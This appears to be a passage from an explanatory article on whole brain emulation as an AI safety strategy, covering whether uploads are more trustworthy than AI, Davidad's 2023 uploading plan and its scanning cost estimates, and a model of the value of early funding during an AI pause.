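Uploads are therefore worth building only where the work needs a human, or one particular human. The 2026 analysis questions whether uploads would be more trustworthy than AI even in those cases. Developers can train and test an AI far more thoroughly than a person, and even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly in a situation no human has ever faced. This concern is fair, but people have thousands of years of experience judging one another and very little judging AI, so they would be at least somewhat better at judging an accurate upload.

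Researchers could also use an upload as a reference for human values, for example to study how a person changes their mind after long reflection or why they feel guilty. According to the analysis, this is unnecessary because language models already know a great deal about human values, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. This is convincing if developers only need to know what people value, but less so if they need to know how a brain makes someone care, since text describes guilt without containing the mechanism that produces it. However, one emulation would represent only one person's values, and long-term reflection is the behaviour that current models of learning are least able to reproduce.

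A third idea is to upload a good person and gradually make them more intelligent, hoping to reach a superintelligence with human values. But drugs can change someone's personality through quite small chemical effects, and large increases in intelligence would require much bigger changes. This route would also be safer only if everyone else stopped improving AI designed from scratch while the upload caught up.

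### Davidad's fast programme

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, thinks uploads could arrive much sooner. In 2023 he presented a plan at a workshop held by the Foresight Institute, which promotes the idea of developing human-aligned software minds before unaligned general AI. He called the plan the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The uploads could then work on AI safety faster than ordinary researchers.

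In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad argues that a scan can leave out most of a cell's chemistry. People react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far, so fast thinking must depend on electrical signals across cell membranes and on chemicals crossing the tiny gaps at synapses. A scan would still have to measure the proteins in those membranes, perhaps dozens of kinds. He gave a 70% chance that this would be a serious obstacle.

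Davidad estimated the cost of imaging a human brain by assuming that technicians first expand it 11-fold in each direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres. One light microscope would take 1.9 × 10^14 seconds to image the expanded brain. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

Davidad thought further research could make X-ray scanning ten times faster, in which case 300 beamlines (stations at a particle accelerator) could scan the brain for $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish few kinds of protein, so this cheaper plan works only if researchers can infer which proteins a synapse contains from its size and shape.

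Scanning costs look like less of an obstacle than they did in 2023, since the combination of expansion and fast microscopes described earlier would also cost a few billion dollars. The argument about reaction times has a more serious flaw because, as one reader pointed out, useful thinking takes minutes or longer and may require synapses to change. An emulated safety researcher who could not remember its earlier work would be of little use, however fast it ran.

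Davidad expects AI to help with the programme in stages. AI already traces neurons in images, and he thinks it will next model their activity, then control microscopes so that they collect more useful data, and then design the equipment. Running a huge microscope factory without people would come last. Jain and Lichtman (2026) also expect AI to drive progress in brain mapping and to produce more sophisticated simulations of neural circuits.

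Sandberg, who took part in the same discussion, worried that researchers could keep adjusting a model's settings to match the data and never notice that something was missing from the model. AI would help most with that problem once it understood neuroscience as well as the best humans do, but by then general AI would have arrived before uploads. Faster research makes uploads more likely to exist eventually, but does little to make them arrive first.

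### Would a pause in AI leave time for uploads?

Uploads could still matter if governments stopped AI development before it went much further. The reader who suggested starting with mice supports emulation research under such a ban, because researchers can check an emulated mouse against a real one, while nobody has an equally clear test for whether a superintelligence is safe. The essayist who wrote on net harm replied that emulation research is research on general AI, so it would gradually undermine the ban.

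The 2026 analysis estimates what early funding would be worth in this case. Suppose a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, uploads need T months, and spending money now brings them forward by d months. The chance that this makes the difference between uploads arriving before the collapse and after it is about:

h × d × e^(−hT)

The result is largest when h = 1/T. With T at 12 months and d at 0.3 months, $100 million could add at most 0.9 percentage points. The author uses 0.3 points as a more typical value, then multiplies by a 1% chance that such a pause happens and uploads are useful, and by an assumed ten-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. The $100 million would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million.

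The estimate assumes that uploads take only a year, which requires AI good enough to run most of the research and a pause that allows people to use it. If governments banned AI before that point, human researchers would probably need at least 20 years. A pause would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years if its risk of collapse were 5% each year, and only a 12% chance if the risk were 10%. Early funding would be worth more in such a pause than the analysis suggests, because there would be no advanced AI to redo the work in a few months.
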